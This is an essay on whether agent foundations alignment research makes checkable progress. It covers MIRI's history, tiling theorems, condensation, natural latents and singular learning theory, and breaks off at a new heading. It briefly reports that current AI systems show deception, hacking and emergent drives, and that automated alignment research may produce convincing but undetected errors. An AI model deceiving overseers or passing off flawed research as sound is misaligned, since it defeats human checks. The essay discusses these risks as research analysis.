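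*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an essay on LessWrong, says that nobody seems to know exactly what the field should be doing, and calls it a discipline "in search of a paradigm". It also says that people have no vocabulary for separating the results a research agenda has proved from the agenda's general direction, which other results might serve better. This makes an agenda hard to criticize, because supporters can say the direction is still right when a result turns out to be a dead end, and can point to a theorem when critics attack the direction.

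The argument continued in 2026, two years after MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team. Richard Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) praised agent foundations and drew several doubtful replies. One commenter's impression was that "not much has come out of agent foundations". Another, who had contributed the main idea behind an early result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, called the field "extremely fun" but did not think it had much to do with aligning the AI systems that companies were then building. His opinion carries some weight because he was criticising work he had helped start and still enjoyed.

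Dai used the same discussion to argue that misjudging progress could have done much more harm. He claimed that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. Asked for evidence, he cited a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013, said he could find no clear retraction of it, and reported what a former MIRI researcher had later told him. This is suggestive but far from conclusive. The reply to him was that such a plan would at least have "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team that never completed that step would never reach the dangerous one. That safeguard would fail if the team mistook a subtly wrong theory for a finished one. MIRI never claimed to have completed the first step, so its judgement was good enough to avoid that particular mistake.

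## The defenders' case for theory without quick tests

Most defenders of agent foundations accept that the work gets little quick feedback. They argue that the quick feedback available comes from the wrong systems, that nobody can recognise progress without some theory, and that several of the most useful theories in science had no application at first. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and some defenders need much more from the theory than others.

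### Strong signals from the wrong systems

Researchers can run an experiment on a current AI model in an afternoon, but the result may not hold for a far more capable one. Alex Altair (2025) goes further in *Agent foundations*. He thinks experiments on existing models would be no use to him, because those models do not display what he is studying. He accepts that experiments suit other questions, such as how existing models are dangerous.

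John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI, makes a more cautious version of this argument. He worries that findings about current neural networks will not carry over to future ones, or will stay true but stop being useful. For example, researchers might work out how a single chatbot's words affect the world, but a later system might work more like a society of chatbots talking to one another. Researchers could then learn little from those findings about what the system would do.

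Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the safety methods that would work on a far more capable system also work on current systems, but that 50% of the methods that would fail on the more capable system work on current ones too. Passing even a perfect test on current systems then multiplies the odds that a method will work on the more capable one by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about how the two kinds of system are related. If the figures were 90% and 30%, a pass would triple the odds. So the argument depends on how closely current systems resemble later ones, and it gets weaker as AI improves.

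The resemblance may already be considerable. In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraising appeal, an employee wrote that current systems were confirming MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and emergent drives. If so, these systems already show part of what a theory of agency should explain, and Altair's claim is too strong.

Theorists can also get some evidence from current models. In the discussion of Altair's essay, Cole Wyeth wrote that he had predicted language models would be reasonably good at imitating Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is built into AIXI, without extra training, and apparently they are. The prediction could have failed, so it counts as some evidence, although Wyeth called the connection very loose and the result doesn't show how to align anything.

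The argument also applies to theory. A theorem about an ideal agent is relevant to a future machine only if the machine resembles the ideal, and nobody has tested that either. Doubts about today's systems make experiments less valuable without adding to the value of theorems.

### Knowing what counts as progress

Soares argued in 2015 that researchers without a formal understanding of a problem may not be able to tell when they are making progress. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) similarly argues that engineering works well mainly in fields with a solid theory, and that trial and error usually fails unless a theory has already narrowed the search. Yudkowsky has compared aligning AI without such a theory to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus.

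Altair also thinks that decades of living among people have given him enough data about agents. He argues that people already know the laws underlying AI, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them. A chemist, by contrast, could not have worked out the laws of matter by thought alone, because everyday experience fits too many possible laws.

History doesn't clearly support the claim that theory has to come first. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, has pointed out that people made cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. She was arguing that deep learning's success without a theory doesn't mean a theory is impossible. But her examples also show that engineers can make progress before they have a theory. Steam engine builders could tell that an engine had improved if it pumped more water with the same coal.

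Defenders can reply that an engine builder could survive a burst boiler and try again, whereas people may not get a second chance with a very powerful AI. This is reasonable, but it depends on how dangerous the first failure would be and isn't a general truth about how researchers recognise progress.

A theory also has to be right to provide a good standard, since a subtly wrong definition gives researchers a clear standard too. Yudkowsky suggested a more modest standard in a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote. He expected the techniques that reach real AI systems to have very simple cores, and thought the main benefit of the work was posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". Outsiders can check fairly quickly whether a problem meets this standard by reading it and trying to solve it. The Löbian obstacle meets it well, but that doesn't show that a solution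 would make AI safer.

### The precedents

Defenders often point to theories that later had important uses. Soares cited Turing, Shannon and Bayes in his reply to Dewey, and Rice (2020) notes in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* that people at MIRI also mention Maxwell. A commenter on Altair's essay gave a longer list, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure that does not simply repeat.

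Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out what computation is without inventing the transistor, if they had thought it necessary to save the world. Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his experience would have suggested the idea of a computing machine.

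Altair also wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given mathematical statement is provable. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction makes the precedent less helpful to agent foundations, because Turing had a precise question and could prove that the answer was no. Alonzo Church had also answered it, using a very different definition of computation, and the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This was strong evidence, without any experiment, that both were right. Agent foundations has no agreed question like Hilbert's, and Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

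He also mentions cosmologists, who cannot experiment on the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions and explosions mostly right. But cosmologists had telescopes, and nuclear physicists had years of laboratory measurements. Much of the commenter's list also rested on observations or measurements. The anonymous critic of Altair's essay replied that those theories succeeded because scientists then tested, corrected and sometimes discarded them.

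The critic's point about forgotten failures is also a serious objection to such lists. The commenter with the longer list accepted it, but replied that most experiments fail too, and that a rare success can be valuable enough to justify many failures. This is true, but the time spent on failures depends heavily on feedback. Suppose one theory in a hundred succeeds and each attempt takes ten researcher-years. Each success then requires 1,000 researcher-years on average, including the failures. If a test could expose each failure after one researcher-year, the total would fall to 109 (99 for the failures and ten for the success). The precedents are good evidence that theory can prove valuable without early applications, but poor evidence about how often it does, or whether it would do so before a deadline.

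### What each defender needs

Rice and Manheim's four arguments for HRAD help here because each requires a different kind of feedback.

| Argument | A defender | What the work must provide | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Wei Dai | Some insight that helps with safety | One clear case in which the insight helps |
| Deconfusion | Several people at MIRI | Clearer concepts, which may remain inexact | Whether people can state and settle questions they previously could not, and design safer systems as a result |
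| Precise specification | Demski, who thinks it possible | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced agent | Building a simple agent from the theory and seeing whether it behaves as expected |
| Prediction | Wentworth | A theory of roughly how any agent will behave | Predictions about people, animals and current AI models |

The most ambitious argument, for a theory of all agents, is also the easiest to test. A single agent that doesn't fit would count heavily against the theory, and there are plenty of agents to check. The claim that someone will eventually build an agent from a precise theory is harder to test, because the next attempt might work however many have failed. Deconfusion is harder still to test, because people can feel less confused without being any closer to the truth.

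Wentworth told Rice that he was mainly working towards a theory that predicts. He called this case "both sufficient and true", though he said HRAD could be the top priority without it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics instead, but they would make almost no progress. In another reply to Rice, a commenter familiar with MIRI doubted that anyone could develop a general predictive theory while AGI was still new. The commenter expected mathematics to improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning, partly by showing that they had been using the wrong concepts.

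A major disagreement is whether informal improvements are enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that people can only build complicated things on very exact foundations. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the circuits that do the addition, because the answer is almost always right. Other programmers can therefore build on her code, and others on theirs. An inexact theory is useful only for conclusions close to it. For example, anyone who knows about evolution can see that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but nobody could build something as complicated as a search engine on that kind of reasoning.

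Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works two or more levels up. Agent foundations would have to work across at least two levels, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to AGI. If each step of reasoning is right 70% of the time, a two-step argument is right 49% of the time and a four-step argument 24%. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to work across those levels, so he doubts that even successful deconfusion would do much for alignment.

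A reply to Rice's post questioned this definition, arguing that a precise theory is valuable because people can measure how much accuracy they lose when they simplify it. Economists know that the assumption of perfect rationality is false, but they can estimate roughly how wrong it is, which makes it more useful than a more accurate psychological theory whose errors they cannot track. An ideal theory of agency could be useful in the same way, but only if researchers measured how far real systems depart from it. That would require observations, so this defence of idealised theory depends on the kind of evidence critics want.

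Ngo objected to the method more than the aim. He told Rice that he was very excited about deconfusion, but he wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Someone who needs only clearer concepts has no special reason to prefer theorems, and might learn faster in a field with more data.

### Realism about rationality

Precise specification and prediction both require a precise theory to exist. In September 2018 Ngo coined the name "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, says that the participants do not agree on what they disagree about.

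Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, since it is messy in people, animals and neural networks. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *p* = *mv*. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write down a short formula that calculates it from an organism's traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo doubted, for example, that there was an ideal decision theory, and said that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to such doubts.

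Demski replied that this was not what he disagreed with Ngo about. He did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world" either. He also thought fitness was a better precedent than Ngo allowed, because it belongs to the theory of evolution, which explains why organisms have the parts they do. There is exact mathematics too. If offspring inherit a trait *z* unchanged, its average in the population changes in one generation by

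Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *w* is the number of offspring and w̄ its average. This is a simple case of the Price equation. Breeders of fast horses can use it if they count the foals of fast and slow horses, although no formula gives those counts in advance. A theory of agency might similarly be exact about how some quantities are related while leaving others to measurement.

Kosoy defended something closer to realism. She argued that people should expect simple theories of fundamental things but not of arbitrary ones. For instance, a fairly simple theory explains how planets form continents, but no simple equation describes the coastline of Africa. Human brains are arbitrary in this sense, but she considered the rules for forming good theories from evidence even more fundamental than physics.

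Another participant answered that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The familiar way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A method that takes about *n*<sup>2.8</sup> steps is harder to describe, and one that takes about *n*<sup>2.4</sup> is much harder. Kosoy replied that a simple method exists if any fixed power of *n* is acceptable. Both can be right, because there may be a simple theory of adequate reasoning but no simple theory of the efficient reasoning that real AI systems use. Logical induction fits this pattern, since its criterion is short but its algorithm is far too slow to run.

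In a third exchange, one participant imagined two groups of early astronomers, one convinced that planets move in circles and the other that no simple rule would ever describe them. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors found the answer. Ngo replied that sociologists who took the first group's attitude to human happiness might spend a long time writing "increasingly elegant equations" based on unjustified simplifications. The astronomers also had the advantage of being able to compare their circles with the planets' positions in the sky.

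In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He cited no new result there, so his change of mind is only modest evidence for realism. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, thought the question was still open. A theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate others. His example was Kleiber's law, a pattern biologists observed in which an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Theorists later explained this by the way bodies distribute resources, but they knew what to explain because others had measured it.

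If a precise theory of agency exists, weak feedback may be temporary. Once researchers find the right definitions, their results should start to fit together and apply to real systems, as happened with computation. If there is no such theory, feedback will stay weak, because each new definition will capture only part of what people mean by agency and researchers will keep having to replace it.

In the early years, a search for a precise theory looks much the same whether or not the theory exists, and the difference emerges slowly. Suppose the theory is as likely to exist as not, and that if it exists, researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding decisive evidence for it. After ten years without success, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to 37%. If the yearly chance is 1%, it falls only to 47%. Partial successes raise the probability, and logical induction is some evidence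 that at least part of good reasoning has a neat mathematical description. A decade without a complete theory should therefore make people somewhat more doubtful, but it is far from showing that no such theory exists.

### How the researchers judge their own progress

Altair's everyday checks are modest. He questions his assumptions, looks for papers on the same ideas, and tries out his thoughts on other researchers. In a dialogue about how chaos theory became an established field, he and a colleague, Elizabeth, discussed what a paradigm would be for a subject that is more like mathematics than science. One possibility he raised was a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. Such agreement would be a visible sign of progress, but researchers could also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

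Demski said he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency, and AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" while people remained so confused. This suggests he could judge the work by whether his own confusion goes away. Shah asked whether Demski believed that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will happen in time. Demski agreed with the first claim and somewhat agreed with the second, but did not agree with the third. He said his view was closest to another possibility Shah had raised, that current ways of building AI were so likely to end badly that he saw no better option. So evidence of slow progress would not necessarily change his mind, although a promising alternative might.

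Kosoy did not say in this debate how she judges her own work, but she pointed to learning theory, in which researchers prove limits on how badly an algorithm can do on new data. This gives them a definite goal, because a limit is either proved or not, and a tighter one is better. Although Shah objected that the known limits for deep learning are too loose to be useful except in special cases, researchers can at least measure how loose they are.

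Wentworth has described his tests in the most detail. He studies "natural abstractions", meaning summaries of the world that many different kinds of mind would end up using. In his example of a gas in a box, collisions between the molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so even a superintelligent observer soon knows nothing useful about the gas except its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. His formal version of such a summary is a "natural latent". An observer must be able to work it out from many separate parts of a system, just as they could estimate the energy from any small region of the gas. It must also account for everything the parts reveal about each other.

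Wentworth can test this theory on ordinary physical systems without waiting for powerful AI, and readers can quickly suggest cases and raise objections with almost no effort. He asked why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to dependency charts, consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether that format could describe any system. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. The reader gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C, and said that no diagram could explain why it isn't −96°C, so chemists have to run a simulation.

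A more practical test failed. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and a colleague spent three to four months on an image editor that would let users change meaningful parts of a picture by adjusting natural latents inside a neural network. They took the easiest route at every step and hoped to learn something even if the editor failed. It worked badly, they learned little, and both came to think it had been a major mistake. This supports the defenders' claim that premature tests can be uninformative, since a hasty program can fail even if the theory behind it is right. But two years earlier, Wentworth had written that theory moving faster than expected while practice moved slower could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. He wasn't too worried then because the difference was small. The anonymous critic of Altair's essay thought Wentworth should have been more worried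 after the editor failed.

Wentworth also tries to reduce the harm from choosing a wrong direction. In *The Plan* (2023), he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that obstruct many plans, because these are likely to matter for plans nobody has thought of yet. This precaution is sensible, but it will not help if all the plans he considers share a mistake.

At the end of 2024 he wrote that his results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people, but that they would have to work three to four times faster to be on track. A year later he described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem, and said he did not yet know what the next one would be. One reader thought he was making little progress and had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake that Francis Bacon attributed to the followers of Aristotle. The reader admitted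 they had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

The MIRI employee whose personal opinion was that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" also defended MIRI's willingness to fund work whose value is hard to demonstrate. The employee repeated a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can show the value of their work within an hour, which is why the colleague had a salary. The employee added that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of working, meaning that projects succeed about as often as people there predict. Donors could check this if MIRI published its past forecasts alongside the results.

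## Whether the subject or the institution was at fault

MIRI's agent foundations researchers kept much of their work private, had little contact with academia and hired from a very small pool of people. These conditions could have slowed research on any subject. If they made it hard to tell progress from drift, similar work done in the open should show clearer progress, but if the difficulty comes from the subject, researchers should face it wherever they work.

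Secrecy does not fully explain MIRI's weak feedback. Open Philanthropy's reviewers failed to see the point of several MIRI papers in 2016, two years before MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy. John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI, has published his plans and results for years, but at the end of 2025 he still did not know how he would next make progress on the core problem. Neither case is much evidence about the effects of isolation or staffing, because MIRI was as isolated in 2016 as it was later, and Wentworth works mainly with one colleague, David Lorell.

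### The team after MIRI

The former team has had little money, which limits what anyone can conclude from its output. When Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, he had been out of a job for just over a month and had no grant. He asked readers to support him with monthly payments through Patreon. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest payment level to earn a salary, and others urged him to add higher levels. Demski also planned a research project with volunteers and wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he had no funding for it.

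His position later improved. According to his January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he obtained funding during 2025 for that year and 2026, and he was seeking money for 2027. He had worked with four mentees in the spring of 2025, and their weekly meetings had continued.

The team as a whole found no comparable replacement for MIRI. One LessWrong user first thought MIRI's decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking with the researchers, the user decided the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them set their own agendas. The user then spent several weeks helping them look for one. The team had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Another user thought it should not try to, because researchers exploring separately might find a better direction than any they could agree on in advance.

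The result was AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received relatively small amounts. Its organisers still expected individuals to apply separately for most of their money. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has listed Demski both as an independent researcher and as a research scientist at AFFINE.

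Richard Ngo thinks agent foundations was short of money long before 2024. In August 2026 he argued that Open Philanthropy had badly underrated MIRI. In the year Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million, it gave almost $10 million to universities and their affiliated groups and $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI therefore received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending, and became a small part of a field it had founded. In the discussion that followed, one commenter added that only a few people have ever seriously looked for a physics-like theory of intelligence, while enormous effort has gone into deep learning.

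Ngo has a stake in this argument because he now works on agent foundations, though he was fairly dismissive of the subject during his first five years in AI safety. More money would probably have produced more results. It is less clear that it would have produced better feedback, because even well-funded researchers have to wait for a powerful machine before they can test a theory on one. So the number of papers published since 2024 matters less than the checks they have passed.

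### Tiling without proofs

Demski's main result since leaving MIRI concerns tiling in agents that maximise expected utility, which do not face the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues say that one agent *trusts* another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its own later versions.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that plans to pay expects

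½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

and an agent that plans to refuse expects nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying is a pure loss, and an agent using standard decision theory refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would gain by rewriting itself into one that pays, so its way of deciding does not tile.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. A UDT agent pays the $10, so it seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, but when Demski wrote *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in August 2024, he knew of no theorem that proved this.

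Demski and colleagues start with a version of UDT that chooses a complete policy, π, saying what to do in every possible situation. For any policy that includes self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy that leads to the same outward behaviour without it. For example, if π has a robot rewire itself and then turn left, eff(π) has it pretend to rewire itself and then turn left. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects the outcome:

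E(utility | π) = E(utility | eff(π))

Every policy with self-modification then has an equally good twin without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The proof is valid, and anyone can check it in a few minutes. But Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying", because an agent that makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision. Real agents have to do new thinking when they meet a new situation.

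Their second theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses one action at a time, which can fail in a different way. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then has its memory of the choice erased and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *p*, green is worth $10*p* and red $5(1 − *p*), so it presses red whenever *p* is below one third, although green both times would be better. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to coordinate its two choices.

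The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. The agent then does not strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

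A third theorem more specifically requires the agent to expect to do at least as well by letting its later self choose whatever is best as by naming the best action now. This is much closer to what people mean by trust, because the agent relies on a decision it has not yet made. But according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem also requires the agent to know everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

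*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove this requirement. It shows that if the agent's trust in its later choice falls short by ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. It then uses a learning agent based on logical induction and argues that the average error shrinks to zero over time. The agent's choices in different situations must still be independent in a particular sense, or the agent must meet another condition, such as continuing to explore its surroundings.

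This follow-up is a good sign, because anyone who builds on a theorem has to read its assumptions closely and may find that one is too strong. But it may not be an outside check, because the learning agent it uses comes from a 2023 paper by Demski, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Its proofs are also much longer and harder to check than the ones it extends.

The tiling results support the institutional explanation to some extent. UDT had existed for 15 years and MIRI had studied tiling for 11, but a theorem that takes a few lines to prove became public only after Demski had left. The proof is too easy to have caused the delay. Perhaps the researchers spent their time on other things, or thought the result too weak to publish. MIRI may also have had better results that it kept private, since in 2018 Nate Soares mentioned an unpublished solution to the original tiling problem.

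The theorems are still far from applying to real machines. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches, and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they provide significant practical advice. Their paper treated self-modification as a special class of action that always works. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, made the model somewhat more realistic by allowing any action some chance of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. In his January 2026 update he called this an incremental improvement. He also wants to know when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents progress by AI. MATS lists this as a question for his students, so it remains open.

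### Condensation and natural latents

Sam Eisenstat, another of the former MIRI researchers, has developed a theory of concepts called condensation. It addresses a problem that any theory of alignment must eventually deal with. People want to tell an AI system about harm or honesty, but the system may divide up the world completely differently. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the theory measures the clerk's work by the total amount of text fetched.

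For example, suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. Each needs five pages of its own material and the same ten pages on differential equations. The clerks could organise these pages in three ways:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids | Pages fetched for populations | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 20 | 20 | 20 |
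| One complete notebook for each question | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A shared notebook on differential equations and a short one for each subject | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Only the last arrangement is as efficient as possible for every set of questions, and it is also the only one that separates the material into meaningful subjects. The first would be good enough for ordinary data compression, which aims only to reduce total length.

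In the formal theory, random variables replace the notebooks, and entropy, a measure of information in bits, replaces the page count. For any set of questions *S*, the total is the sum of the entropies of the variables tagged with at least one question in *S*, excluding information that more widely shared variables already reveal. This total is never less than the joint entropy of the answers to *S*. A condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every *S*. Eisenstat's main theorem is that if two people find nearly perfect condensations of the same questions, their concepts approximately correspond, so each person can translate the other's.

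This theorem would be very useful if it applied to people and AI systems, but perfect condensations do not always exist, even for tiny problems. For example, someone could toss two coins and ask whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Each answer contains one bit, and any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits. In a perfect condensation, a clerk asked only the first question would fetch one bit, so the other bit would have to be in variables not tagged with that question. A clerk asked any two questions would fetch both bits, which leaves nothing for a variable tagged with only one question, so the other bit would have to be in a variable shared by the second and third questions alone. The same reasoning requires another bit shared by only the first and second questions, and a third bit shared by only the first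 and third, but there are only two bits in total.

A perfect condensation also requires that a single answer reveal everything in the concepts behind it. This is nearly true for a tight cluster, because one point shows roughly where the cluster is. It is false for a biased coin, because one toss reveals very little about the bias. The theorem is mathematically sound but applies only in favourable cases, and nobody has shown that concepts such as harm are among them.

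Demski places most of his hope of formalising agency and alignment in condensation, but he lists serious gaps in the theory. It ignores the cost of computation, and he finds it difficult to justify the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, except by its results. He thinks the best test is to work through many more examples and see whether the concepts the theory picks out are the intuitively meaningful ones. Researchers can do this in days, but they must rely on their own intuitions to judge success.

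Condensation has passed a better check than this. In 2026 participants in a research residency proved that any natural latent, the concept Wentworth and Lorell study, can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Two groups had therefore arrived at closely related definitions, which is some evidence that both have found something real. It is much weaker than the evidence Church and Turing provided for their definitions of computation, because Eisenstat and Wentworth had similar aims and belonged to the same small community, and their theories cover only some of the same cases.

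Open publication also produced corrections. One reader of Demski's review noticed that adding a variable that never changes, and so contains no information, makes two essentially identical models count as different under Eisenstat's definition. The flaw is small and probably easy to repair, but a few colleagues can overlook this kind of flaw for years. Another reader suggested using condensation to organise the memory of AI systems that retrieve stored documents, which would give the theory a practical test.

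A third reader was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general. The reader's impression was that such theories are too general to make progress on, need questionable assumptions to prove even basic theorems, and leave out something crucial, such as how much computation is needed. The reader admitted to being bad at mathematics, but the description fits both tiling and condensation fairly well. Public discussion helped researchers find a fault in a definition quickly, but it did not help them judge whether the definition was a step towards safe AI.

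### The people the work needs

Demski, now working outside MIRI, still needs the unusual kind of mathematician that MIRI found hard to hire. In his MATS profile, he says a student's suitability is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A student with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and one with no philosophy might not understand which assumptions and theorems are worth studying.

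This suggests that the staffing problem came at least partly from the subject. In a field with quick tests, a mathematician with poor judgement about what matters soon finds out and can learn from the results. In agent foundations, researchers need good judgement from the start, so only a few people can do the work. MIRI's preference for like-minded recruits probably made the staffing problem worse, but a more open institution would still have faced it.

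Ngo's favourable judgement of agent foundations does not settle whether the work is progressing either, because it concerns what the researchers are trying to do and how little harm they are likely to cause. He considers the field the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, and so the only part that is reliably good to promote. He also believes that some early results, including the work on decision theory, contain very deep insights, but he concedes that nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes their depth obvious.

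Demski has begun to look for quicker feedback. Alongside the theory, he tries to guess what practical advice for AI engineers would eventually come out of it, so that they can try the ideas on current systems. By January 2026 he had found someone interested in running experiments. A successful experiment could itself be useful, but it would provide little evidence about the theory, because the advice is a guess about where the theory will lead and does not follow from any theorem.

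### Singular learning theory

MIRI may instead have chosen the wrong topics within a promising subject. One LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding was unlikely to yield much, but was optimistic about other research that the commenter counted as agent foundations. This included natural abstractions and singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe.

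Singular learning theory explains why the number of parameters in a neural network is a poor measure of its complexity. In ordinary statistical models, each parameter adds the same amount of complexity. In a neural network, many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so the network can be much simpler than its size suggests. Watanabe instead measures complexity with the learning coefficient, λ. The share of parameter settings whose error is within a small ε of the best possible is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, so a smaller λ means that good settings are easier to find by chance. In an ordinary model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2.

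A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct output is always zero. Its average squared error is *a*²*b*² if the inputs have an average square of 1. An ordinary model with two parameters might instead have an error of *a*² + *b*². Let both parameters range from −1 to 1:

| Error allowed | Good settings in the ordinary model | Good settings in the network |
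|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00785% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000785% | 0.79% |

When the allowed error falls by a factor of 100, the share of good settings in the ordinary model also falls by a factor of 100, so λ = 1. In the network, the share falls by a factor of only about 7.1, which is roughly 100<sup>0.43</sup>, so the measured λ is 0.43. This measured value approaches the exact value of ½ as the allowed error gets smaller.

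Nobody can count the good settings of a network with millions of weights, but researchers can estimate λ near the weights that training has produced. They let the weights wander at random around these values, with a pull towards low error, and record how much the average error rises. With *n* training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (*n* / ln *n*) × (average error while wandering − error of the trained network)

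If a network trained on 60,000 images has an average rise of 0.01, its estimated coefficient is about 55. An ordinary model with 10,000 weights would have a coefficient of 5,000. Researchers can check the method on small networks where the exact answer is known, and they can measure a network repeatedly during training to see whether the estimate changes when the network learns something new. Either check can fail, and researchers can run both without waiting for a more powerful machine.

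This is a much better feedback loop than the one for tiling or condensation, and it shows that mathematical research on alignment can use measurements. But singular learning theory is better seen as a different subject from agent foundations. The learning coefficient describes how a network fits its data, and researchers could calculate it as easily for a program that labels photographs as for one that pursues a goal. It doesn't describe what an agent is, when an agent should trust its successor, or how an agent should choose between actions. Ngo made a similar distinction in the 2026 discussion, grouping this work with mainstream learning theory and counting research on what an agent is as agent foundations.

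In singular learning theory, too, a researcher can quickly check whether an estimate of λ is accurate, but not whether knowing λ will help keep a far more capable system safe. Another participant in that discussion listed the theory among the parts of technical AI safety that seemed real, but said that none of them was ready to be built into AI systems.

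## The argument over automated research labour

MIRI and the outside critics of agent foundations made different objections, and automated research labour would affect them differently. MIRI's leaders thought the work was too slow for the time left. If AI systems could do research tasks with little or no human work on each step, the same programme might finish sooner, which would directly address this objection. The critics objected that researchers had no good signal of whether they were making progress. Automation would address that only if it also improved the checks on the research. Otherwise, a team that had drifted away from the original problem would just produce irrelevant theorems faster.

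Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute draw a similar distinction in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to make the next one safe. The plan could fail because nobody finds a method, in which case people would at least know it had failed. It could also fail because the research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody notices. Extra labour makes the first failure less likely, but it could make the second more likely if it produces more research than anyone can check.

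### How much faster the work would go

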